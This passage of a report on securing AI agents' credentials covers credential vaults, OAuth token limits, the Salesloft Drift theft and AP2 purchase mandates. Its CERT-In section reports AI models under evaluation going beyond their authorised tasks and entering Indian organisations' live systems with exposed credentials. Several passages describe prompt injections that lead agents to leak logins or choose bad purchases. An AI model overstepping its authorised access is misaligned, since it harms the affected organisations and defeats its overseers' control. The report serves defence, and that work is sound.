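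The researchers built eight prototypes, one of them for booking a weekend trip. The agent searched for flights, held a hotel room, bought a non-refundable ticket and sent passport details to the airline. The platform added fare tracking and a newsletter subscription unprompted. By default, four of these six actions went ahead without the user's approval. With preferences switched on, the agent had to ask before any action the user had not explicitly allowed, and it declined the action if the user was not there to answer.

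Preferences also have to accompany the data. MCP has no dedicated field for them, so the researchers put them in a general-purpose one. In a prototype that researched a phone across eight technology publishers, the publishers that honoured the preference stopped logging the agent's requests, but the model provider's log hardly changed. A preference sent this way takes effect only where the recipient complies.

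Current products offer only some of these choices. In October 2026, the researchers examined the documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies. Of the 29 products to which the question applied, 14 let users opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising. Only six of the 30 let users refuse human review. "Temporary" conversations also lasted beyond the task: Perplexity kept them for 24 hours, Google's Gemini for 72 hours and Claude for 30 days. The researchers did not test whether the settings work.

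Unless the agent ran entirely on her own computer, Ana could not check for herself whether it had kept her passport number.

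## Keeping secrets out of the model's context

Ana's agent has to handle her passport number, because the airline needs it, but not her airline password. The agent only needs to be logged in, and another program can enter the password for it. A service called a credential vault makes this possible by storing secrets and attaching them to approved requests, so that the model never sees them.

### Why a pasted secret is hard to recall

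Suppose Ana types her airline password into the chat. An ordinary program keeps a secret in a dedicated store that only a few trusted processes can read, but an agent system may copy it much more widely. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the conversation history, logs, memory, code that the model writes, and error messages as places where copies can end up. Developers built most of these to store and retrieve text, so deleting the original message leaves the copies in place. Ana cannot track them all down, so her only safe course is to change the password.

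Secrets also reach agents without anyone pasting them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes how coding agents inherit whatever credentials are on the developer's machine. Many of the leaking skills that Chen and colleagues found had printed secrets into the context as debugging output.

Kenney and colleagues divide the route from a pasted secret to lasting harm into five stages.

| Stage | What happens | In Ana's case |
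|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a message, prompt, file or tool setting | She types her airline password into the chat |
| Propagation | The system copies it into histories, logs, memory, code or error messages | The agent saves the password for her next trip |
| Trigger | An injection, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error leads the agent to reveal or misuse it | A web page contains hidden instructions to send saved logins |
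| Execution | The credential's permissions let someone read, change, delete or spend | A thief logs in and opens her bookings |
| Persistence | The credential keeps working outside the original agent and session | The password still works months later |

Training a model to resist injection makes the trigger less likely. A vault works earlier, preventing introduction and propagation by keeping the secret out of the model's context. The agent's logs and memory then have no copy to leak, even if an attacker manipulates the model. Execution is harder to prevent, because an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation its permissions allow.

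### How a credential vault works

Kenney and colleagues describe Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product. It keeps a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The record contains the service's address, the secret and the way to attach it. If Ana's airline accepted requests from programs, a booking would go like this:

1. Ana or the travel company stores the airline credential in the vault, outside the conversation.
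2. The agent receives a list of connector names, such as "airline", but no secrets.
3. The agent names a connector and submits its request.
4. A trusted component outside the model compares the request's destination with the address in the record.
5. If they match, the component attaches the secret and sends the request. A request to any other address goes out without the secret.
6. The agent receives the airline's reply.

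The check in step 4 compares addresses and does not involve the model's judgement, so an attacker cannot defeat it by rewording an instruction.

Several agent platforms do much the same with placeholders. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a sandbox (the isolated environment where an agent runs code) that contains a meaningless string in place of each key. When a request leaves the sandbox, a program at the boundary replaces the string with the real key. Developers can allow this replacement for any host or, as Anthropic strongly recommends, only for approved hosts. OpenAI's *Shell* describes a similar feature, as does Docker for its own sandboxes. In such a sandbox, the coding assistant that read every variable on a computer while looking for its configuration file would have found placeholders instead of keys.

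Anthropic previously ran code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection then only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and that an attacker who stole the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered limiting what the tokens could do, but did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token.

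The user still has to get the secret into the vault without typing it into the chat. In the method described in OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the agent names the secret it needs, the user types it into a masked field, and the program writes it straight to the store. However, OpenClaw leaves its placeholder system off by default and lets users store values that agents can read and print. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent software in general still lacks standard practices for handling secrets.

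### Password managers

Airline customers usually log in through a web form, and password managers now offer vaults for such logins. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in October that 1Password had built one for Browserbase, which runs web browsers for agents. A year later, 1Password (2026) announced that it was working with Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on the same service for personal agents.

In the version for Claude, the agent sends 1Password a request when it reaches a login page. 1Password shows the request to the user, who can approve it, choose a different login or refuse. After approval, 1Password's browser extension fills in the password only if the page matches a website saved with that login, so a look-alike airline site would not receive Ana's password. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through.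 If the submission fails, the extension clears the form before Claude looks again. Claude sees the name of the login, the username and the saved websites, and learns whether the attempt worked. The service does not yet support passkeys and may not work on sites that use a "Sign in with Google" button.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a similar arrangement, in which Google Password Manager logs in without sharing the password with Gemini. 1Password asks for approval again in each new session. Google instead keeps a list of sites that Gemini may log in to automatically, and users can remove a site at any time.

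### The vault experiments

Kenney and four colleagues, all employees of Corvic AI, tested their company's product using its own account. On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments from inside the sandbox where Corvic runs agents' code. The sandbox could use a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in one experiment and a connector for GitHub in the other.

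The researchers wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance. Some probes looked for the secret in the sandbox's variables, in the files where programs usually keep credentials, and in a request that the agent's code had prepared. Others sent requests to unapproved destinations, including echo services, which return whatever they receive and so would have revealed a leaked secret. The researchers also tried to reach the cloud provider's internal address for issuing credentials, in case the sandbox could obtain a different credential there.

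A sandbox with no network connection would pass most of these tests, because nothing could leave it. The tests therefore included a positive control, a request to GitHub that could succeed only if the vault attached the secret. It succeeded, although the agent's code had supplied no credential. In the negative controls, the echo services received no secret and OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication, as expected. So the vault was attaching the GitHub secret to requests for GitHub and withholding it elsewhere.

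All 16 security probes passed, but the FRED connector did not work. It was set to send the key in a request header, but FRED requires the key in the web address, so it rejected the request. The key did not leak, and Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure with a secure outcome. The failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence, because without a successful request the researchers could not confirm that the vault was attaching the key. Most of the support for the design therefore comes from the GitHub connector.

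Sixteen hand-picked probes can show that a vault behaves as described in those cases, but not how often it fails. Kenney and colleagues say that no confidence interval would be meaningful. Their search for secrets relied on common formats and names, so it could have missed an unusual one. They did not test redirects or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. They also did not run a standard set of injection attacks against an agent using the vault, which they consider the most valuable next step.

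They also did not run the same probes without a vault. In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) made that comparison for their own vault, which can also restrict the form of each request. When a prompt asked for an API key, two systems that gave secrets directly to the agent disclosed the key in every trial, while CapSeal never did. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request. None of the three systems leaked login keys for remote machines, so that test showed no benefit from the vault.

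Jin and colleagues also tried to make each system use its credential outside the task, such as for a request to an unauthorised host. No attempt succeeded, even against the systems without a vault. The experiment is therefore evidence that CapSeal can hide a key, but it does not show how well CapSeal prevents its misuse.

### Leaks that a vault can miss

Vaults control outgoing requests better than they control replies. Anthropic warns that if a program uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. The sandbox then holds a new bearer token, even though the original secret stayed in the vault.

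An approved service could also send the secret back, for example in an error message. OpenClaw lists this as a limit of its design. CapSeal removes credentials from replies. The Corvic experiments did not test this kind of leak, because all their echo services were unapproved destinations that never received the secret.

A vault also gathers many secrets in one place, which makes it an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and applications. In June 2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to secrets it stored for users' applications and advised affected users to replace them. The disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret. If the travel company kept all its customers' logins in one vault, a similar break-in could expose Ana's password along with everyone else's.

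### Holding a secret and holding its power

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without a vault. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two.

| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Secret sent to an unapproved address | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Long-lived token used again elsewhere | 20 | 8 |
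| Secret leaked in logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

These scores are ordinal judgements. They rank threats but don't measure them, so the fall from 25 to 4 for a pasted secret does not mean that a vault removes 84% of the risk. The people who chose the scores also work for the vault's maker. Their ranking of the remaining threats is more persuasive, because a company has little reason to exaggerate the problems its product leaves unsolved.

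The highest remaining score is for an over-privileged connection, one whose credential allows more than the task needs. It falls only from 20 to 15, as it would if one rating dropped from 4 to 3 and the other stayed at 5. A vault controls who can read a credential and where it can go, but the service that issued the credential sets what it can do. If a token allows file deletion, an agent using it through the vault can still delete files.

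Ana could run into this problem even if the vault works perfectly. She approves the login to her airline account, and 1Password enters the password without showing it to the agent. The agent is now logged in as Ana, and her account also contains a July flight to visit her parents. A hidden instruction or a misunderstanding could lead the agent to cancel that flight, and the airline would treat the cancellation as hers. 1Password lists this among its accepted risks. Its guarantees cover how the password is stored, approved and delivered, and only the agent's safeguards apply after login.

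The vault still limits what an attacker gains. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for AI agents in healthcare. Someone who takes over an agent can do harm by sending requests through the vault's proxy, but cannot obtain the keys and use them elsewhere later. Ana would likewise lose the July flight, but her password would stay secret and she would not have to change it.

An agent that can read Ana's email could still use a password-reset link to choose a new airline password, so the vault does little good unless she also restricts access to her mailbox.

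The vault does not hide the contents of her account either. If the agent opens a page that shows her passport number, the model receives the number, and Anthropic's service keeps the session transcript until the developer deletes it.

Even if Ana changed her airline password after every trip, the agent could still cancel her July flight the next time she let it log in. To prevent that, the airline would have to offer a login that allows booking but not cancelling.

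## Credentials with narrow and temporary powers

A credential with narrow powers permits only certain actions, such as letting Ana's agent book flights but not cancel them. The usual way to issue one is OAuth, a family of standards that let a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The harm a stolen or misused OAuth token can do depends on its limits.

### How OAuth works

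Suppose Ana connects her mailbox to the travel agent program. Ana is the user who owns the data, and the program is the application that wants access to it. The service is the mail system that stores her messages. The authorisation server, which the mail company usually runs as well, checks who Ana is and issues tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange for agents that use MCP tools, and ordinary applications follow much the same steps:

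1. The travel program opens the authorisation server's page in Ana's browser and lists the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in on that page, so the program never sees her password. She reads the list and consents.
3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the program with a temporary code.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that matches a value it sent in step 1, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
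5. The program attaches the token to every request to the mail service, which checks the token before it answers.

The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana again.

Ana makes her decision once, in step 2. After that, the mail service checks only whether the token is valid and covers the request, so it enforces her wishes only as far as they are built into the token's limits.

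### What each limit prevents

A *scope* is a short label for a group of permitted actions, such as reading mail. If the agent's token has only the scope for reading mail, the agent can't use the token to send mail from Ana's account, even if it makes a mistake or follows a hidden instruction. But each service defines its own scopes, and a scope for reading mail typically covers every message in the mailbox.

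The second limit is the token's intended recipient. Without it, a tool that receives Ana's token could use it with other services that trust the same authorisation server. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707), an internet standard written by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets the application specify which service it wants to use. The authorisation server can then make the token valid only for that service. A flight-search tool, for example, could not use its token to open Ana's calendar.

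McGuinness, in a proposed extension to OAuth, points out that an authorisation server may ignore an application's request for a restricted token and issue an unrestricted one. RFC 8707 gives the server no standard way to report which services it accepted, so Ana's travel program could hold a much broader token than it requested without detecting it.

Asking for several services at once also widens a token. As Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, such a request covers every scope at every service. If Ana's agent needs to read her mail and write to her calendar, and requests both in one token, it asks for

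{read, write} × {mail, calendar},

which is four rights instead of two. The extra ones are writing mail and reading the calendar. Two separate tokens would avoid this.

A token with a short *lifetime* is useless to anyone who finds it after it expires, for example in an old log. Jones and colleagues give the example of a token that lasts one minute. A refresh token weakens this protection, because a thief who steals it may be able to obtain new access tokens until someone cancels it. For applications that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an app on Ana's phone, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token after each use. If someone later presents the old one, the server can infer that two parties have a copy.

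Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. RFC 9449 defines a protection called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The application creates a public and a private key, and the authorisation server links the token to the public key. The application then signs a statement for each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce that signature. DPoP does not help if the thief also copies the private key, and it does not stop a manipulated agent from misusing its own token.

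A credential can also limit the details of an action. Ordinary scopes cannot express "one flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros", so RFC 9396 lets an application send a structured description instead, with fields that the service defines, such as an action, a place or an amount. The authorisation server can show these details to Ana and attach them to the token. The airline's system could then refuse a 420-euro booking, even if the agent had lost her price limit when it summarised a long conversation. This works only if the airline has defined such fields and checks them. Signed mandates apply a similar idea to payments.

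### Two tokens for Ana's mailbox

Ana's travel company could ask for a token that gives full control of her mailbox for 90 days, or one that gives read access to a single booking thread for 15 minutes. In the table, we assume that both are bearer tokens and that a thief obtains one while it is still valid.

| What a thief could do | 90 days, whole mailbox | 15 minutes, one booking thread |
|---|---|---|
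| Read | Years of correspondence, including the passport scan | The booking emails and their attachments |
| Send | Messages in Ana's name | Nothing |
| Delete | Security warnings that might alert her | Nothing |
| Enter other accounts | Many of them, by requesting password resets | Perhaps the flight booking |
| Keep access | For up to 90 days, unless someone cancels the token | For up to 15 minutes |

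A thief could still do harm with the narrow token. Many airlines let anyone with the reference number and the passenger's surname open a booking, and the thread would probably contain both. But Ana could deal with that theft by calling one airline, whereas if the broader token were stolen, she would have to check every account that uses her email address.

The lifetimes differ by a factor of 8,640, but the risk does not fall in proportion, because a thief who is already inside the travel company's systems can copy a token and use it at once, and a program needs only seconds to download a mailbox. Against that thief, restricting the token to one email thread matters more than the expiry time.

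### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen tokens that the company Salesloft held for hundreds of other companies. Salesloft owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many businesses connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift stored the tokens for these connections.

The Record's *Salesloft* reports the security firm Mandiant's findings on the cause. The intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June, later got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment, and stole the tokens there without needing to trick the chat agent.

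Google's threat team saw the intruder then export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August, and search it for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The stolen tokens also covered hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

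The infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) reported that the intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, studied it over several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all.

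Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. This does not seem to require permission to export every support case, so a narrower scope would probably have prevented most of the loss. Access tokens that expired after 15 minutes would not have stopped an export that took three. They might have interrupted the intruder's days of preparation, but only if the intruder had no refresh tokens, which Drift also held.

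One kind of limit did restrict what the intruder could access. The intruder used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but could open only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies.

The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the intruder tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the connection only from approved network addresses. This restriction ties a token to those addresses, much as DPoP ties it to a key. According to CyberScoop, many companies don't use it because the setup is manual, often laborious, and requires every supplier to cooperate.

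Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, also recommends using it. DPoP might have stopped the Drift intruder, but only if Drift had stored its private keys somewhere safer than its tokens. If both had been in the same cloud environment, the intruder could have taken them together.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, and Google cancelled the email tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline and changed the stolen credentials. Cancelling the tokens could not recover the exported data, and Cloudflare did not hear of the problem until 23 August. In late October, intruders again stole and used tokens, this time from Gainsight, a program companies use to manage customer relationships. *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta's controls kept the intruders out that time too.

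### The cases disclosed in India

In the Indian cases, the agents themselves used credentials that no one had given them. On 15 October 2026, CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, published a critical warning about AI agents in its *Advisories*. Several AI model providers had told the agency that, during research and evaluation on the internet, their models had gone beyond their authorised tasks and entered live systems belonging to Indian organisations.

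The agents read business records that included personal and confidential data. Some of the credentials they used were exposed in application settings or public code repositories. Other access came from overly broad cloud roles, the sets of permissions that a cloud service gives to a program or user. Agents in separate operations found and used the same exposed credential. None of the affected organisations noticed the access until they heard about it from the AI provider, which had discovered it in an internal review.

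Ana's comparison of two tokens would not have helped these organisations, because an agent with even a very narrow token may find a more powerful credential while it works. Whoever issued the exposed credential has to protect against that. With a short lifetime, a key in an old repository would already have expired. Proof of possession would make a copied key useless, and a narrower cloud role would limit what the agent could read.

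CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses conventional, and all of them can be exploited without an AI agent. But the way they come to harm an organisation seems new. In the Drift theft, a criminal set out to steal data, whereas these companies' data was exposed because someone else was testing a model.

### Delegation and impersonation

If Ana's agent logs in as Ana and cancels her July flight, the airline's records show only Ana.

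Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*. The agent has the user's rights, within the token's limits, and the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. Even a narrow token, such as one that works only once, allows impersonation if it identifies its holder only as Ana. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can detect that it is acting for the user.

RFC 8693, the standard that Jones and colleagues wrote, provides a way to obtain a delegation token by exchanging others:

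1. The agent's program sends the authorisation server a *subject token*, which represents Ana, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent.
2. It specifies the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
3. The authorisation server checks both tokens and applies its own rules about which programs may act for whom.
4. It can then issue a composite token that identifies both Ana and the agent.

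With such a token, the airline could let agents book flights but require Ana to cancel them herself. It could also block a misbehaving agent without locking her out, and would be able to tell from its records which of them had acted. If the travel program passed part of the job to a helper agent, the token could also record that chain of delegation.

A program can also use the exchange to trade a broad token for a narrower one before it calls another service. But the standard does not require a lasting link between the two, so cancelling the original does not necessarily cancel the new one. If Ana disconnects the travel program, tokens it has already obtained this way may keep working until they expire. A composite token also does not show whether Ana or a hidden instruction prompted a request.

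### Why MCP servers must not pass tokens on

An agent that uses MCP often reaches a service through an intermediate program called an MCP server. For example, Ana's agent might call a calendar server, which then sends a request to the company that stores her calendar. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that such arrangements may span several organisations, so they involve more relationships than the one between a user and an application.

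The MCP rules forbid the calendar server from forwarding the token it received from the agent, even though that would be the simplest design. The server may accept only tokens issued for itself, and to call the calendar company it must obtain a separate token from that company's authorisation server.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. If two services accept the same token, an attacker who takes over one can use it at the other. An agent that holds a token for the calendar company can bypass any limits the MCP server enforces, such as a cap on the number of requests, by contacting the company directly. The company's records may then attribute a request to the wrong program. The company may also trust a forwarded token because it assumes the MCP server has checked it, when the server has only passed it along. The company would then be a confused deputy,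 acting on authority that no one had verified.

Even with separate tokens, a dishonest calendar server can misuse its own token for Ana's calendar. The ban prevents it from also using a token meant for someone else, and prevents others from using the calendar server's token elsewhere.

The latest version of the rules is dated 28 July 2026, and WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, confirmed in September that it was current. This version requires applications to name the intended service whenever they request a token, as set out in RFC 8707, and requires servers to reject tokens meant for other services. Its list of changes also clarifies that an application must not reuse its registration credentials with a different authorisation server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

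Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and the rules for it are meant for servers that an agent reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates with the agent directly should take its credentials from that computer's environment. A careless agent may find them there, as the coding assistant with the missing configuration file did. Even where the web rules apply, WorkOS writes that developers still widely leave out the name of the intended service and the server's check of that name.

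### Coarse permissions, unknown needs and repeated requests

An agent can use a narrow token only if the service offers one. Ana's token for one booking thread would be hard to obtain, because mail permissions usually cover the whole mailbox. RFC 9396 provides a way to describe smaller permissions, but mail companies do not have to support them. Until they do, the travel company could run a small program that holds the broad token and passes only the booking thread to the agent. The model and its supplier would then receive less of Ana's mail, but an intruder who broke into the program would still get access to the whole mailbox.

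It is also hard to know in advance which permissions an agent will need, so the MCP rules include *step-up authorisation*, which lets an agent begin with few permissions and request more as it works. For example, if Ana's agent has permission to search for flights and then tries to book one, the airline's server refuses the request and replies with the scope that booking requires. The program sends Ana back to the authorisation server. If she consents, the program receives a new token and tries again.

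Requesting access as it is needed is much better than granting everything at the start, but a token can still accumulate permissions during a task. When a program requests more access, the rules advise it to ask again for all its earlier permissions too, so that it does not lose any. By the end, the token may combine permissions that the agent never needed at the same time. Using a separate token for each step and discarding it afterwards would avoid this, but would require more requests.

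The other problem arises at the start, if the server does not specify which scopes an operation needs. Under the rules, the program should then request every scope on the server's published list. The protocol's developers reason that a general-purpose program lacks the information to choose scopes for each service, and that the user and the authorisation server can decide. They intend the list to contain only the minimum for basic use, but they name publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. When a server's developer makes that mistake, the program will ask Ana to approve every possible scope, and she is no better able than the program to choose among them.

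People who see too many permission requests may tire of them and approve without reading, while some users decline long lists of permissions altogether. *Security Best Practices* offers three compromises. A server can ask for only what the current operation needs, add permissions that people commonly use with it, or also include those it expects the program to need soon. The paper recommends the second option, which gives up some least privilege to reduce interruptions.

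For Ana, a single detailed request could be better than any of these. "Book one flight to Lisbon for up to 300 euros" is narrower than a general permission to book and easier to judge than a list of scopes. This kind of request suits tasks whose limits the user can state beforehand, but not "sort out my travel problems", because Ana would not know what she was authorising.

### Standards for agent identity

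The four IETF documents on intended recipients, token exchange, proof of possession and detailed authorisation are already published standards, although services can choose whether to support them. The MCP rules are based on OAuth 2.1, an update to the core of OAuth that was still a draft when the July 2026 version of the rules cited it.

OAuth lacks an agreed way to combine these parts for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing documents do not consistently represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. One company's service might therefore fail to recognise the agent named in another company's token. McGuinness proposes a common format that would also classify the actor, so that a service could tell an agent from other kinds of software. The proposal is one person's draft from April 2026, not an IETF standard, and that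 version expired on 1 November.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, is working on IPSIE, a set of common security requirements for business software. Okta, which helps to lead the work, highlights two parts that are relevant to the Drift theft. One would let services warn each other about security problems as they happen, which might have alerted Cloudflare three days earlier. The other would standardise how services cancel tokens, so that a company could cut off a compromised supplier everywhere at once. In November 2025, Okta was still urging software companies to adopt these controls.

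In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a proposed project that would show how organisations could use existing standards to identify software agents and control their access.

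## Payment tokens and signed purchase mandates

Ana's card details are a bearer credential that works at almost any online shop, up to the card's limit. Payment companies can limit this access by giving the agent a substitute number that works only for certain payments. They can also require a signed record of what Ana has authorised.

### Card tokenisation

Card tokenisation replaces a card number with a substitute called a payment token. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, promotes it as a way to make online and mobile purchases more secure. Payment tokens differ from OAuth tokens, which let a program into an account. A typical payment works like this:

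1. Ana registers her card with a wallet provider.
2. The card network issues a payment token and records which card it stands for, along with any limits on its use.
3. The airline submits the token as if it were a card number.
4. The network checks the limits, looks up the real number and asks Ana's bank to approve the payment.

The airline never receives the real number, and the token's limits reduce what anyone else can do with it. A thief cannot use a single-airline token at other shops. With a 300-euro maximum, neither a thief nor Ana's own agent can buy a 420-euro ticket. An early expiry time protects a payment token just as it protects an OAuth token.

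Tokenisation hides the card number from the agent only if Ana enters it somewhere the model cannot read. The shopping skill on ClawHub obtained a payment token, but only after the full card details had passed through the model's context.

A payment token also contains little information about what Ana wanted. A token that allows 300 euros at a particular airline could be used to buy a flight to either Lyon or Lisbon.

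### What the agent payment schemes prove

A merchant receiving an order from an agent may want to know who the agent is, what its user agreed to and which payment the agent may make. The main schemes started by addressing different parts of this problem.

| Scheme | What it mainly proves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Who the agent is | The agent signs its requests to a shop, which checks the signature against a key that Visa recognises |
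| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Which agent may use a card | Mastercard registers agents and ties payment tokens to them |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | What the user agreed to | The user signs a record of the limits, which merchants and banks can check |
| OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol | Which payment the agent may make | Stripe issues a payment token for one merchant, with a maximum amount and an expiry time |
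| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | What the user agreed to, and which payment that covers | The user or agent signs two linked records, one for the purchase and one for the payment |

Each of these proofs establishes something different. An airline that recognises Ana's agent can tell it from an unknown bot, but still does not know whether she wants this flight. A payment token capped at 300 euros limits the agent's spending without showing what she wanted to buy.

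A merchant may therefore need to support several schemes. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for one protocol to dominate, because probably none will. The payment company Ant International is working with Visa and Mastercard to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

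### The five roles in AP2

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase between five roles.

| Role | Job | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the product, assembles the order and carries out the purchase | The travel agent program |
| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may use a payment method and issues a limited payment token | Her card wallet |
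| Merchant | Sets the price and contents of the order, and checks that the agent may buy it | The airline |
| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the payment belongs to the order, then processes it | The airline's payment company |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is about to sign and obtains her consent | A confirmation screen in her wallet app |

One company can fill several of these roles, or even all of them.

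The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the system as a potential attacker. It forbids the trusted surface to use a language model and requires deterministic code for every check. A stranger's email might lead Ana's agent to request a 340-euro payment, but the code would still reject the request because it exceeds the 300-euro limit.

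### Checkout and Payment Mandates

A mandate is a signed digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. In AP2, the *Checkout Mandate* covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The *Payment Mandate* covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, if one is involved, the card network.

Each mandate has an open and a closed form. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, such as a maximum price or a list of acceptable airlines. A closed mandate authorises one finished order.

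A shared hash binds the two closed mandates to the same purchase. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. Let *c* be the final order, signed by the airline, with its flight, price and terms. Both closed mandates contain the value

*h* = *H*(*c*).

The airline recomputes the hash from its current order and compares it with the one in the Checkout Mandate. The payment processor makes the corresponding comparison for the Payment Mandate. If someone attached Ana's authorisation for one flight to another order, the hashes would differ and the payment would fail.

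### Buying with the user present

If Ana is available to approve the final order, the purchase goes like this:

1. Her agent assembles an order, and the airline signs it.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods are available and selects one.
3. The trusted surface shows Ana the order and the payment. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and it creates both closed mandates.
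4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends this token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which compares the mandate with its order.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order and takes the money.
7. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

This mode has no separate spending limit. If the order costs 340 euros and Ana approves it, the payment goes through, so the protection depends on her reading the screen. AP2's designers acknowledge that an ordinary online checkout can often replace this procedure.

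### Buying with the user absent

Mandates are more useful when Ana wants the agent to buy a flight while she is asleep. Beforehand, she uses the trusted surface to approve open mandates containing her conditions and the agent's public key.

When the agent finds a flight, the airline signs the order as before. The agent then signs both closed mandates with its own private key and presents them with the open ones. The airline and the payment companies check the signatures, and each compares the closed mandate it receives with Ana's conditions. If a merchant cannot tell whether an order meets those conditions, it can require her to return and confirm the order.

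Someone who steals an open mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key, as with proof of possession in OAuth. AP2's documentation also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour.

Duplicate purchases are harder to rule out. Two 280-euro flights would each satisfy a limit of 300 euros per purchase. AP2 forbids the agent to use the same open mandate for another order unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous order, and this rule must be enforced outside the agent's model. The credential provider, network and processor may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. Unless one of them does, Ana depends on the travel company's code to prevent a second purchase.

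### Selective disclosure

An open mandate can reveal more about Ana than a company needs to know. For example, if she accepts any of four airlines, the one that gets her booking doesn't need to know about the other three. AP2 uses *selective disclosure*, which lets the agent reveal some parts of a signed record and hide others without invalidating the signature.

For each part that the agent may hide, the signed record contains a fingerprint instead of the value:

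*d* = *H*(*s*, *v*),

where *v* is the value, such as an airline's name, and *s* is a random string called a salt. To reveal the airline, the agent supplies *s* and *v*. The recipient recomputes *d* and checks that it appears in the signed record. Without the salt, a curious recipient could hash the names of all likely airlines and look for matches. The trusted surface can also add decoy fingerprints to disguise how many airlines Ana listed.

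Using two mandates also limits the information each party receives. The airline needs the order but not Ana's spending limit. A seller that knew she would pay up to 300 euros might raise its price to match. The credential provider needs the amount, but not the list of goods. This separation is weaker when one company has several roles. For instance, an airline that processes its own payments might receive the open Payment Mandate and see Ana's limit.

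### Ana's 300-euro limit

Suppose Ana signs open mandates before going to bed. The Payment Mandate expresses amounts in cents, so "under 300 euros" becomes a maximum of 29,999. It also names the card to charge and the airlines that may receive the money. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable airlines and flights.

We can follow three purchases through the system. The first is a good flight for 280 euros, and the second is a flight for 340 euros. The third is a poor flight for 290 euros, with two stops and a night in an airport. The agent chose it because a seller had hidden instructions in the fare description.

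| Stage | Who checks what | 280 euros | 340 euros | Poor flight, 290 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
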